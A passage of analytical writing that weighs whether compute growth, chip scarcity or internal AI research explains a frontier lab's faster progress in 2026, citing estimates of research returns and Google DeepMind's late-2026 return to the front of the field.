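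Compute can't be the whole explanation. In Whitfill and colleagues' compute-only model, using Ho and Whitfill's estimate of the returns to research, experimental compute would have to grow nearly 70-fold a year instead of fourfold to double the pace without faster growth in training compute. Even Anthropic, whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, probably did not expand its experimental compute that quickly.

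Tadepalli's other evidence is Google DeepMind's return to the front of the field in late 2026. If a company's internal AI had become the main source of its progress, Anthropic and OpenAI should have pulled further ahead of a rival with weaker models. Google's success is easier to explain if chips and ordinary research still matter a lot. But Google could also have closed the gap in public models while its internal ones stayed behind.

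The price of chips affects what Anthropic's experience implies for a future shortage. If chips were already so scarce in 2026 that the company could add few of them, it doubled its pace despite a shortage, and another may not slow it much. If it could still buy or reassign many chips, some of the acceleration depended on them, and a real shortage would remove that part. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, but distinguishing between these cases would require figures from before and after October 2025.
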